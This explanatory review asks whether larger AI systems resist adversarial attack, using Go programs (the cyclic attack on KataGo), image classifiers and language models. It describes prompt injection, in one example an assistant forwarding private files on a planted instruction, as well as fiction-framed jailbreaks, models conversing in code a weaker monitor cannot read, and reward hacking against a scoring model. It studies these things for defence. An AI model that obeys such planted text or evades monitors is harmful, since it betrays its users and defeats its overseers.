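# Whether scale buys adversarial robustness: evidence from Go, image classifiers and language models

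## What it means for a larger model to be harder to attack

Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps behaving correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Ordinary testing reveals little about it. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues pointed out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). But an attacker searches for an input that causes a failure and can reuse it once they find it.

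Larger AI models tend to make fewer mistakes on typical inputs. Researchers disagree about whether they are also harder to attack, partly because "larger" can mean at least five different things and "harder to attack" at least three. A model can improve in one sense without improving in another. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, programs that play the board game Go, and language models.

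### Three kinds of attack

The standard example for images is a picture of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and this changed the label assigned by GoogLeNet, an image classifier of that period. The new label was "gibbon", according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

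In Go, the attacker is the other player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far stronger than any human. Researchers call the program under attack the victim and its opponent the adversary. The adversary follows the normal rules, placing a stone or passing on each turn, though its play looks strange. The victim ends up with a large ring-shaped group of stones and does nothing to save it until the adversary is one move from capturing the whole group.

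Attackers target language models with text. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to help with something the developer trained it to refuse, for example by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party. For example, someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the assistant forwards private files because a stranger planted a sentence in the page telling it to. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two by whose wishes the attack defeats, the designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many of these weaknesses to the fact that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so planted data can pass for an instruction.

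### What the attacker may do

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, what they may know and what resources they may use. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no limits could swap the picture for a different one. For images, the usual limit is a small number ε, the most the attacker may change any pixel. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, give 8/255 of the brightness range as an example. The limit is meant to keep the correct label the same, since a model that answers "dog" after the attacker replaces a cat with a dog has made no mistake. Jailbreaks have no natural limit of this kind, because the developer wants the model to withhold the harmful output whatever the prompt looks like.

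How hard a model is to attack also depends on the attacker's access. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training). A black-box attacker can do little more than submit inputs and look at outputs, and gray-box access is anything in between. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that researchers who test defences mostly assume white-box access because it permits the strongest attacks.

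| Attack | What the attacker may change | Usual access | What counts as failure | Is the right answer clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image | Any pixel, within a small limit | White-box | A wrong label | Yes, since the limit preserves the true label |
| Go adversary | Its own moves, all of them legal | Gray-box: it can run the victim's network but not read the weights | The victim loses the game | Yes, the rules settle who won |
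| Jailbreak | The whole prompt, with no agreed limit | White-box to black-box | The model gives help that its developer trained it to refuse | Often disputed |
| Prompt injection | Text in material that the model reads | White-box to black-box | The model follows the attacker's instruction | Often yes |

The last column causes much of the difficulty with language models. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers usually have another language model judge the answers. Rando and colleagues complain that many of these set-ups count anything other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when the answer is harmless. A prompt injection is often easier to score, because researchers can check whether the assistant did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email.

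Success rates therefore aren't comparable across threat models. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, makes this point about its own field. A 60% success rate against a Go program means something quite different from a 60% success rate against a chatbot. It is easier to compare whether attacks succeed less often as scale increases, and how fast the resources an attacker needs grow.

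### Attacks that adapt, and training against them

A fixed attack, typically a stored list of last year's jailbreaks, stays the same whatever the defender does. An adaptive attacker studies the defended system and develops a new attack against it. Carlini and colleagues hold that a robust defence must survive fixed attacks, but that surviving them proves very little. One of their examples is gradient masking. Many attacks on images follow the model's gradient, which shows how each small change to the input would change the output. Some defences distort the gradient, so the attack stalls and the defence looks strong, though the inputs that fool the model may all still exist and an attacker could find them another way.

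Comparing a small old model with a large new one on a public list of jailbreaks can be misleading, because the new model's developer may well have trained it on that list. Nasr and colleagues find that tests of language-model defences mostly rely on such lists, or on generic automated searches that use little computation.

Adversarial training, a defence used in all three domains, trains a system on attacks made against it so that it learns to withstand them. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked the current model in each round, added 200 attacked examples to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples from the pool and from clean data. They also strengthened the attack from round to round, because an attack of constant strength soon stopped working. Both the search for attacks and the training on them take compute. Testing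 whether the model also withstands attacks unlike those in the pool requires a new attack.

### Five things that can grow

"Model size" normally means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. By a common approximation, which Howe and colleagues use, training a model with N parameters on T tokens takes 6·N·T operations (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads). Every model in Pythia, a family of open research models, was trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens, so training compute rises in proportion to size. In the newer Qwen2.5 family, Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on 10.5 trillion, so the larger models have more parameters but less training data.

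General capability is the performance a model is trained for, such as playing strength in Go or scores on broad tests of knowledge and reasoning. It can rise without a matching rise in training compute. Wang and colleagues note that better design made KataGo several orders of magnitude more efficient to train than ELF OpenGo, an earlier program that already beat top professionals. Training compute is therefore a poor guide to which of two programs plays better.

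Defence compute is the computation a developer uses to make a model resist attack, mostly through adversarial training. It can be a tiny share of the total, and a developer can double it without changing the model's size. Run-time compute is what the system uses while it answers or plays. A Go program examines possible positions before each move, which researchers count as visits, and a language model may write pages of reasoning before it replies. The operator can change the amount of run-time compute from one move to the next without changing the network.

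When a company replaces a commercial model with its successor, several of these quantities are likely to increase together. If the successor resists attack better, that alone doesn't show which increase caused the improvement.

### Measuring the difficulty of an attack

The most common measure is the attack success rate at a fixed budget, which is how often an attack works when the attacker has a set number of queries, dollars or hours. This is simple, but it doesn't distinguish between models at the extremes. For example, if the budget is large enough to break every model, a small model and a large one both show 100%. Howe and colleagues used different attack strengths on different tasks to avoid this.

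It is often more informative to fix the success rate and estimate how much computation an attacker needs to reach it. Howe and colleagues do this for a success rate of 2%. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines one kind of robustness as the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats the victim at a set rate. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so any measured figure is an upper bound that a better attack could lower.

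The offence–defence slope relates the attacker's budget to the defender's. Let D be the compute that the developer spends on defence, and A the attack compute needed for a given success rate. Suppose that

A = c·D^b

where c is a constant for a given model, attack and success rate. The exponent b is the slope: on a graph with logarithmic axes the formula is a straight line, and b is its steepness. With b = 1, doubling D doubles A. With b = 0.5, doubling D multiplies A by the square root of 2, about 1.41, and the defender has to quadruple spending to double the attacker's cost. Whenever b is below 1, an attacker who doubles spending each time the defender does will succeed more and more often.

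The slope b describes how fast the compute needed for an attack grows. Even when b is below 1, a large constant c can keep that compute high for a long time. A larger model may have the same b as a smaller one but a higher c, which puts its whole line higher on the graph. The two budgets also differ in scope. In the work of Howe and colleagues, A is the compute needed to attack a single input, while D is compute that the developer spends once for all of the model's users.

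### Harder, but not proportionally harder

A larger model can be harder to attack in absolute terms but easier to attack relative to the computation used to train it. In an invented example, a small model takes 1,000 units of computation to train and 10 to attack, while a large model takes 1,000,000 to train and 1,000 to attack. The large model takes 1,000 times as much computation to train but only 100 times as much to attack, so the attacker's computation falls from 1% of the training computation to 0.1%. If training compute replaces D in the formula above, these figures correspond to a slope of two-thirds.

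The absolute cost of an attack matters to an attacker with a fixed budget, while its cost relative to training the victim matters to anyone who hopes robustness will keep pace with investment in larger models. Tseng and colleagues define both measures for Go, where the relative cost has a ceiling. An attacker can always train a copy of the victim, which will win half its games against the original, so winning half the time never has to cost more than training the victim.

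Attacking a larger model takes more computation partly because each try does. A network is usually estimated to perform about two operations per parameter for every token it processes, and an attack that uses gradients also needs a backward pass, which takes about four more. If an attack takes 500 tries against both a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 10 billion, it uses ten times as much computation on the larger model, even though that model is no better at withstanding any single try. Among the Pythia models that Howe and colleagues attacked, the largest has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, so this effect alone could obscure a real difference in resistance. They correct for it by dividing the attack compute by the compute of pretraining, the main stage of training. Within Pythia, both quantities grow in proportion to model size, so the same number of tries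 equals the same share of pretraining compute for every model.

Giving the victim more compute at run time similarly increases the compute an attacker needs. A Go adversary learns by playing against the victim, and each game takes more compute when the victim searches more. Some attackers, however, are limited by their own time rather than by compute. Someone who types jailbreaks into a chatbot by hand spends hours on the work, while the provider pays for most of the computation.

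### Errors that were there before the attack

A more capable model makes fewer errors with or without an attacker, so counting total errors under attack can overstate its robustness. Suppose two models each sort 100 emails into spam and legitimate mail. The weak model gets 60 right, and an attack turns 12 of those into errors. The strong model gets 95 right, and the attack turns 19 of those into errors. The weak model ends up with 52 errors and the strong model with 24, but the attack succeeded on 20% of the emails that each had sorted correctly. The two are therefore equally robust, and the strong model has fewer errors only because it was more accurate before the attack.

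For this reason, Howe and colleagues count an error as a successful attack only if the model was right beforehand, and in their test of harmful requests they count only requests the model had initially refused. Carlini and colleagues note that practice varies between papers, so two published success rates for the same attack may not measure the same thing.

Go has no set of questions that the victim has already answered correctly, and an adversary that won simply by being the better player would not reveal a particular weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a cycle in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats human players, and even amateurs among them beat the adversary.

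## Three views on whether scale brings robustness

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems become more robust as they grow, though none of them says that today's systems are secure. Some expect capable systems to stay easy to exploit until developers work on robustness specifically, which can be called the decoupling view. On the scaling view, more capable models become harder to attack. On the effort view, there is no general law, and robustness depends on the work put into particular safeguards. These views overlap, and some researchers have said things that support more than one.

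### Decoupling: capable systems stay cheap to exploit

In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) conclude that worst-case robustness lags behind average-case capability. Many people expected adversarial attacks to fade as AI improved. They assumed that the static that can fool an image classifier wouldn't fool one as good as a person. Gleave, McLean and colleagues reject this expectation because of Go, where a program that outplays top professionals can lose to an amateur who knows its weakness.

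A system can become more capable without becoming more robust because training mostly improves it on the situations it meets in training. A Go program learns by playing against itself. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it explores too little when its opponent has the same strength and reasoning, so it may never reach the positions it misjudges. It can then become superhuman and still misjudge those positions.

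Go is central to this view because Go programs should be easy to defend. Tseng and colleagues point out that the adversary can only make legal moves, and that the game is a contest by nature, so resisting an opponent shouldn't require weakening ordinary play. The attack on ring-shaped groups is also simple enough that a person can teach novices to defend against it. If superhuman play and some simple defences don't produce robustness in Go, Tseng and colleagues see no reason to assume they will elsewhere.

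Gleave and colleagues add that the attacker can be another AI model. Developers often train one model on scores from another. If the scoring model rates some outputs too highly, the model in training can raise its score by producing those outputs without learning the intended task.

In the October 2024 talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) asked whether the first models able to cause serious, large-scale harm will still be vulnerable to the relatively simple jailbreaks that work today. Gleave called the answer far from obvious. Researchers had written some 10,000 papers on adversarial examples without solving the problem, but more computation and data had solved other problems that resisted a decade of research. Robustness could also improve with scale but arrive too late to prevent such harm.

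Gleave also expected the effect of scale to depend on the attack. Enough adversarial training should be able to eliminate attacks that append a string of odd text to a prompt. Attacks that get the model to adopt a persona might work better on more capable models, which pick up more of the spurious correlations in their training data. Overall, Gleave judged that attackers had a large advantage and that model size changed it little, because bigger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets.

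If this view is right, developing a new attack on a more capable system should still take only a small fraction of the computation used to build the system. Defences would stop the attacks that developers trained against but fail against new ones. Robustness would still be possible. Gleave recommended adversarial training to the large developers, but said it needed to become orders of magnitude more efficient.

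### Scaling: more capable models outgrow their attackers

People who think scale helps don't usually mean that extra parameters are enough. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and their OpenAI colleagues say that scaling up pretraining has brought limited robustness, if any. They hope that capable models will be more robust when given time to reason.

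Refusing a disguised harmful request depends partly on working out what the user wants and whether a rule forbids it. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge who has to apply the law to cases that lawmakers never foresaw. Attackers deliberately produce such cases, and a model with more time to reason should handle them better. Unlike adversarial training, giving the model more time doesn't require the developer to know the attack in advance, and it also improves ordinary performance.

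The comparison also shows that reasoning can't help unless someone has written the rules and the model knows them and can tell instructions from data. Zaremba and colleagues claim progress only on applying known rules to unfamiliar cases. They make an exception for vague rules, since an attacker can often find wording that doesn't clearly break one.

Another view is that robustness depends on how capable the target is relative to its attacker. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) study the capability gap, the difference between the attacking and target models' scores on a general benchmark. They find that attacks succeed much less often once the target is more capable than the attacker. Human red-teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses, improve more slowly than models do, so Panfilov and colleagues forecast that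 people will find jailbreaking steadily harder.

This protects a new model better than an old one, because attackers can use newer models too. Panfilov and colleagues warn that stronger open models put systems already in use at greater risk. They also concede that a few early Llama models resisted attack far better than their capability would suggest, which fits the effort view rather well because those models had heavy safety tuning.

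Scale may also make each round of adversarial training more effective. Howe and colleagues find that larger models need fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, though each round takes more computation. Larger models are also more robust when the attacker moves the adversarial text to a somewhat different place in the prompt. At every size they studied, the offence–defence slope was below 1, which favours the attacker, but this advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more computation than defending it.

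Gleave co-wrote that paper, and the 2024 talk, which was much more pessimistic about scale, drew on an earlier stage of the same work. According to both, attackers are currently ahead. The paper is optimistic because it extends a trend to models much larger than those tested, which had at most about 12 billion parameters.

OpenAI has since tried to make defences improve as models become more capable. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacking model and several defending models against each other, then used the attacker's output to train a production model. They hope for a cycle in which more robust models give attackers better practice and stronger attackers give the next models better training. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), presents this as a way for safety to scale alongside capability, but Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as far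 from solved.

This is a form of self-play, the general method that Tseng and colleagues suspect of causing the blind spot in Go. But KataGo mostly played a copy of itself that was trying to win in the ordinary way, while GPT-Red was rewarded for making other models fail. Wallace and colleagues also used a varied group of defenders, because an attacker trained against only one often settled into a narrow range of attacks. That may answer part of the objection from Go, but not all of it, because Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker and a defender in alternation, and a new adversary still beat the final defender.

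On the scaling view, attackers of fixed ability should succeed less often as models improve. Larger models should get more protection from the same number of training examples, and longer reasoning should make attacks less successful wherever the rules are clear.

### Effort: robustness follows investment in particular safeguards

Xander Davies works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, on a team that tries to jailbreak them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he says people used to think that somewhat smarter models would understand the situation and refuse. His team has not seen evidence that this is the main cause of improvement. Some safeguards have become much harder to break, which Davies attributes to deliberate investment, such as extra training for robustness and separate classifiers that monitor conversations for signs of harm.

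The strongest evidence for the argument is that protection is uneven within a single model. Davies reports that the team needed hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse but only minutes on other harmful topics. A general gain in understanding should have helped with all of them. The particular work companies have put into preventing biological misuse explains the difference more easily.

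Greater capability can even help an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the example of an attacker and a model conversing in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't read. Publishing a model's weights also helps attackers, who can then cheaply train away its refusals and switch off any monitors, however capable the model is.

A competition in which many people attacked many models also supports this view. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between capability and resistance among 13 models. The model's family and how its developer trained it seemed to matter more. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary of the same contest by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation,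 also reports that more capable models were not always more resistant.

FAR.AI, the non-profit behind much of the Go research, now says something similar about language models. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of breaking four leading models differed more than a hundredfold, and calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology". This is compatible with the decoupling view that robustness always required dedicated work. FAR.AI is more hopeful than that view about what existing methods can achieve, but it tested only a selection of known kinds of attack and doesn't certify that the two strongest models are secure.

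If robustness depends on particular safeguards, as the effort view holds, failures in different domains may have few causes in common. Some commenters saw the Go exploit as a quirk of one design. Gleave and colleagues faced such doubts about the first attack they found, which tricked KataGo into passing too early and worked only under the scoring rules that computers use.

The attack on ring-shaped groups is harder to dismiss in this way. It also won occasional games against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without any training against them. Tseng and colleagues then built a Go program on a different type of neural network, and it had the same weakness. The weakness is therefore unlikely to be specific to KataGo, but it could still come from the training method, since all these programs learned through self-play. Someone who holds the effort view can accept this and still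 doubt that it reveals much about chatbots, which learn mainly from text and can mistake data for instructions.

If robustness depends mainly on effort, models of similar capability should differ widely in how hard they are to break, and a more capable successor with no new safeguards should be about as easy to break as its predecessor. A remedy that works in one domain should often be useless in another.

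### Where the views part

Whether size alone helps is the least disputed of the questions, because even Zaremba and colleagues expect little from pretraining alone. If robustness rose steadily with model size across many tasks, with the training method and the attack held constant, that would count against both the decoupling view and the effort view. Comparing models within a commercial family can't settle the question. Dziemian and colleagues found that the more capable Claude models resisted attacks better than the smaller ones, but outsiders can't tell whether all of them had the same safety training.

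**Do the resources spent on defence keep pace with those spent on attack?** The decoupling view would be weakened if new, adaptive attacks on a defended system regularly took more resources than the defence did. The scaling view would be weakened if the attacker's advantage stopped shrinking as models grew, or if newly trained attackers kept breaking models like those trained with GPT-Red using no more resources than before.

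**Does capability or effort explain the differences between models?** Panfilov and colleagues find a strong relationship between capability and robustness, while *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the report of an earlier competition, finds minimal to no consistent correlation. Capability and safety effort tend to rise together in newer models, and companies rarely disclose how much computation goes into safety training, so their effects are hard to separate. The cleanest test would compare models that differ in capability but have identical safeguards. The effort view would be wrong about the main cause if the more capable models proved far harder to break, and the scaling view would be wrong that understanding protects a model if they broke just as easily.

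Results conflict on whether run-time compute improves robustness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found a marginal benefit from reasoning in one model and a negligible one in another. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that it helped smaller open models too, but that longer reasoning made models less robust when the intermediate steps were exposed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that it helps most in models that are already robust. If so, it would increase the benefit of earlier safety work but couldn't replace it. The scaling view holds only if the benefit persists against attackers who know about the extra reasoning and adapt to it. If such attackers failed almost completely, and the defender needed only modest extra compute, the decoupling view would need to be weakened.

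**Do the domains share a cause?** On the decoupling view, Go is a warning about AI in general. That warning would be weaker if a different training method removed the weakness in Go but did not help image classifiers or language models. The effort view would be less plausible if a single remedy worked in all three domains, or if a single measurable flaw in training predicted where systems in each domain fail.

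## Go: superhuman programs that cheap adversaries still beat

Go programs seemed likely to be robust because they are much stronger than people. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other, and the highest rating a human has reached on a widely used international list is 3,877. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's June 2022 network rates about 5,100 when it examines 4,096 positions before each move. At that gap, the highest-rated human should win fewer than one game in a thousand.

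Go also seemed to favour the defender, because the attacker has few legal moves and the game is zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss). An idealised form of self-play provably converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that rock-paper-scissors patterns, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, become rarer in games like Go as the players improve. Once they had published their attack, defenders also knew what they had to stop.

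### Training an adversary against a frozen victim

KataGo picks its moves with a neural network and a search. For each board position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. The search follows those suggestions several moves ahead and corrects the estimates. KataGo trains by playing against itself, and its network learns to predict the moves the search selects and the winner of the game.

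Wang and colleagues kept most of this method but changed the opponent. Their adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which couldn't learn from its defeats. The adversary trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to copy it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The network gave the replies KataGo would play without searching, so the predictions only roughly matched its play when it did search.

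The adversary's network started from random values and was small, with about 1 million parameters to KataGo's 47 million. A random player loses every game against KataGo at full strength and so has little to learn from, so Wang and colleagues first trained the adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo that didn't search. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version, and later they gradually increased KataGo's search to as many as 131,072 visits per move.

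Wang and colleagues' first successful adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early. Training it took about 20 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor, here Nvidia's V100). It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search but stopped working once KataGo searched even a little. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that kept KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. Training a new adversary that could beat the patched KataGo when it played without search took 164 GPU-days. With further training, that adversary learned the attack on ring-shaped groups, which researchers call the cyclic attack.

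### How the cyclic attack works

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

The adversary begins by placing a few stones in one part of the board, where they look doomed. KataGo surrounds them with stones that join up into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary builds a loose wall around the outside of the ring. For most of this time KataGo could still save the ring, for instance by capturing the few stones inside it, but it plays elsewhere. A person who had played for a few months might well see how to save the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the adversary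 captures the ring, a loss large enough to decide the game.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network evaluates a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information returns to where it started, so the network may count the same empty points several times and make the ring seem much safer than it is. Wang and colleagues found some support for the idea that the ring itself is the problem. When they broke the ring by changing a single stone, the evaluations of many KataGo networks changed dramatically, even though the change made almost no difference to the game. They also traced much of the difference to a few channels in one layer, though this shows where the error appears more than why it arises.

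### Cheap to train, and weak at Go

The finished adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues estimated at 14% of KataGo's own. Tseng and colleagues later estimated that KataGo's training took more computation, which lowers the share to about 10%. The adversary played about 1 million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million, but its games took more computation on average because KataGo searched deeply in many of them. A version with about half the training won 94% of games against KataGo with the passing rule at 4,096 visits.

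This adversary is a poor Go player. Wang and colleagues put it on a public server, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. A member of their team who was new to Go also beat it. That completes the cycle they were looking for, so the adversary can't be winning because it is the stronger player.

The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat such programs. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used the same idea to win 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website of example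 games, lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as further programs that lose to cyclic attacks. A person can learn this exploit and use it against half a dozen programs, so it clearly doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves.

### What more search buys

A program that could examine every continuation would never make a mistake, and more search does help in practice, but slowly. The adversary's win rate against the 2022 network fell from 97% at 4,096 visits to 82% at 1 million and 72% at 10 million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they could easily be off by ten points. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

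Deeper search improves the program's judgement of positions. The adversary's lower win rate alone doesn't show this, because a deeper search might just happen to avoid building rings, or the adversary might predict such a victim less well. Wang and colleagues therefore took ten positions from lost games in which the victim still had one last chance to win. It had chosen wrongly in all ten at 1,600 visits, but at 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight.

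The adversary, however, can adapt to search. After training against victims that searched more deeply, it set traps in which the decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture instead of six. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo 1 billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

### Teaching KataGo the positions by hand

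In December 2022 David Wu began adding cyclic positions to KataGo's training. Wu spent several hours choosing examples by hand, and about 0.08% of KataGo's practice games then started from one of them. Even that share stopped the known attack, and by May 2023 the original adversary lost all 400 of its test games against KataGo at 1,600 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against networks trained on these positions. It won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000 visits, though the second figure comes from only 40 games. It still used a cyclic attack, with the ring in a different part of the board.

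KataGo continued to train on such positions, and Wu added more as Go players found new versions of the ring. Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 network, then the strongest, and found two ways to beat it. A new cyclic adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The other adversary used a quite different strategy, which they call the gift attack.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo could normally recapture one stone immediately, but here that would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. Because KataGo can't recapture, an adversary group that had seemed dead comes back to life. The mistake is strange because KataGo trained under that rule and its network receives a list of the moves it forbids. The gift adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, eight times the search this network needs to be superhuman,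 but its win rate falls steeply above about 1,000 visits. A program can detect the trick by searching a small, fixed number of moves ahead, while a cyclic trap can be set up to take effect much later.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks, which again worked against those attacks. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary's fell from 91% to zero at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which made a larger, longer ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Training it from the May 2023 adversary took only 293 more GPU-days, and its win rate was still rising when they stopped.

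Tseng and colleagues suspect that training on known positions narrowed the range of attacks that worked against the December 2023 network. The cyclic adversary that beat it built almost the same shape every time, and Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy that attack at 512 visits. But Pelrine needed only three attempts to beat the same network with the larger ring, even at 4,096 visits, so the earlier adversary had happened to find an attack that was harder to copy.

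### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions only cover attacks that somebody has already noticed, so Tseng and colleagues automated both attack and defense. They started with the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary, trained KataGo and then the adversary, and repeated this nine times. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the current adversary and the rest against itself, which preserved its general skill.

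Each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had just trained on, and it kept beating earlier adversaries. But it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary's strategy would lose to a beginner. With very little search, KataGo remained vulnerable throughout.

After the ninth round of defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary one last time. It won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its ring enclosed a smaller group than before, a change that wouldn't fool a person who knew the trick. A tenth round would probably have stopped this version too, but the result shows that the first nine rounds hadn't taught KataGo to recognise rings in general.

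A real attacker wouldn't have taken part in those nine rounds, so Tseng and colleagues also trained new adversaries against the final version of KataGo. One started from an early checkpoint that predated the cyclic attack but still learned a cyclic attack. They named it the atari adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning the opponent can capture them on the next move. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another, which started from the original cyclic adversary, won 91% and 5% at those visit counts.

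KataGo is already superhuman at 512 visits, so losing 81% of games there is a serious failure. The 4% loss rate is the best defensive result in any of these experiments, but it is hard to know how long it would last. The atari adversary had stopped improving by the end of its training, but the original cyclic adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned to beat KataGo at high search. The last adversary from the nine rounds also won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, so this KataGo still has exploitable weaknesses when it searches deeply.

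KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of this work, pointed out that the atari attack is still a cyclic attack and doubted that the particular variant an adversary finds means very much. Defenders therefore face fewer fundamentally different weaknesses than there are named attacks, but more than a year of training on cyclic positions didn't remove the main one.

### What each side paid

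The table gives the main results, with the victim's search beside each win rate. The last column compares the adversary's total training, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, with the victim's total training.

| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
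| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, hand-made positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more hand-made positions | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
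| KataGo, May 2024, more hand-made positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary of the loop | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary of the loop | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

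Every attack on KataGo described here used only a fraction of the compute that went into training KataGo, as the decoupling view predicts. The fraction rose to about a quarter for the last adversary in the loop, but that figure includes the compute for all the earlier rounds of attack.

The comparison changes if only defence training counts as the defender's compute. Over the nine rounds, KataGo's defence training took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Stopping a known attack therefore took far less compute than finding it. But in adversarial training the defender has to do both. Tseng and colleagues identify the search for attacks as the bottleneck in their method and suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less compute. They think that with enough varied attacks, adversarial training might eventually secure a Go program completely.

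New attacks also took more compute after defence training. Wang and colleagues guessed from their retrained adversary's progress that it would need around 10,000 GPU-days to win 90% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The original adversary had passed 90% against an undefended KataGo after about 1,200 GPU-days, so a defence that used less than a thousandth of KataGo's practice games would have raised the compute needed about eightfold. Wang and colleagues called their estimate rough, and it may well be too high, because a year later the adversary using the larger ring won 75% of games against a better-trained network after 3,671 GPU-days in total. The compute an attack needs depends partly on what the adversary happens to discover.

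These results don't give a value for the offence–defence slope in Go. Estimating it would require measuring how much compute an adversary needs to reach the same win rate, at the same number of visits, after different amounts of defence training. But in the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues stopped training some adversaries once they could beat KataGo at hundreds of visits, and others at 16 visits, when the budget ran short. Wang and colleagues said it would be useful for future work to measure more precise scaling laws for this kind of training.

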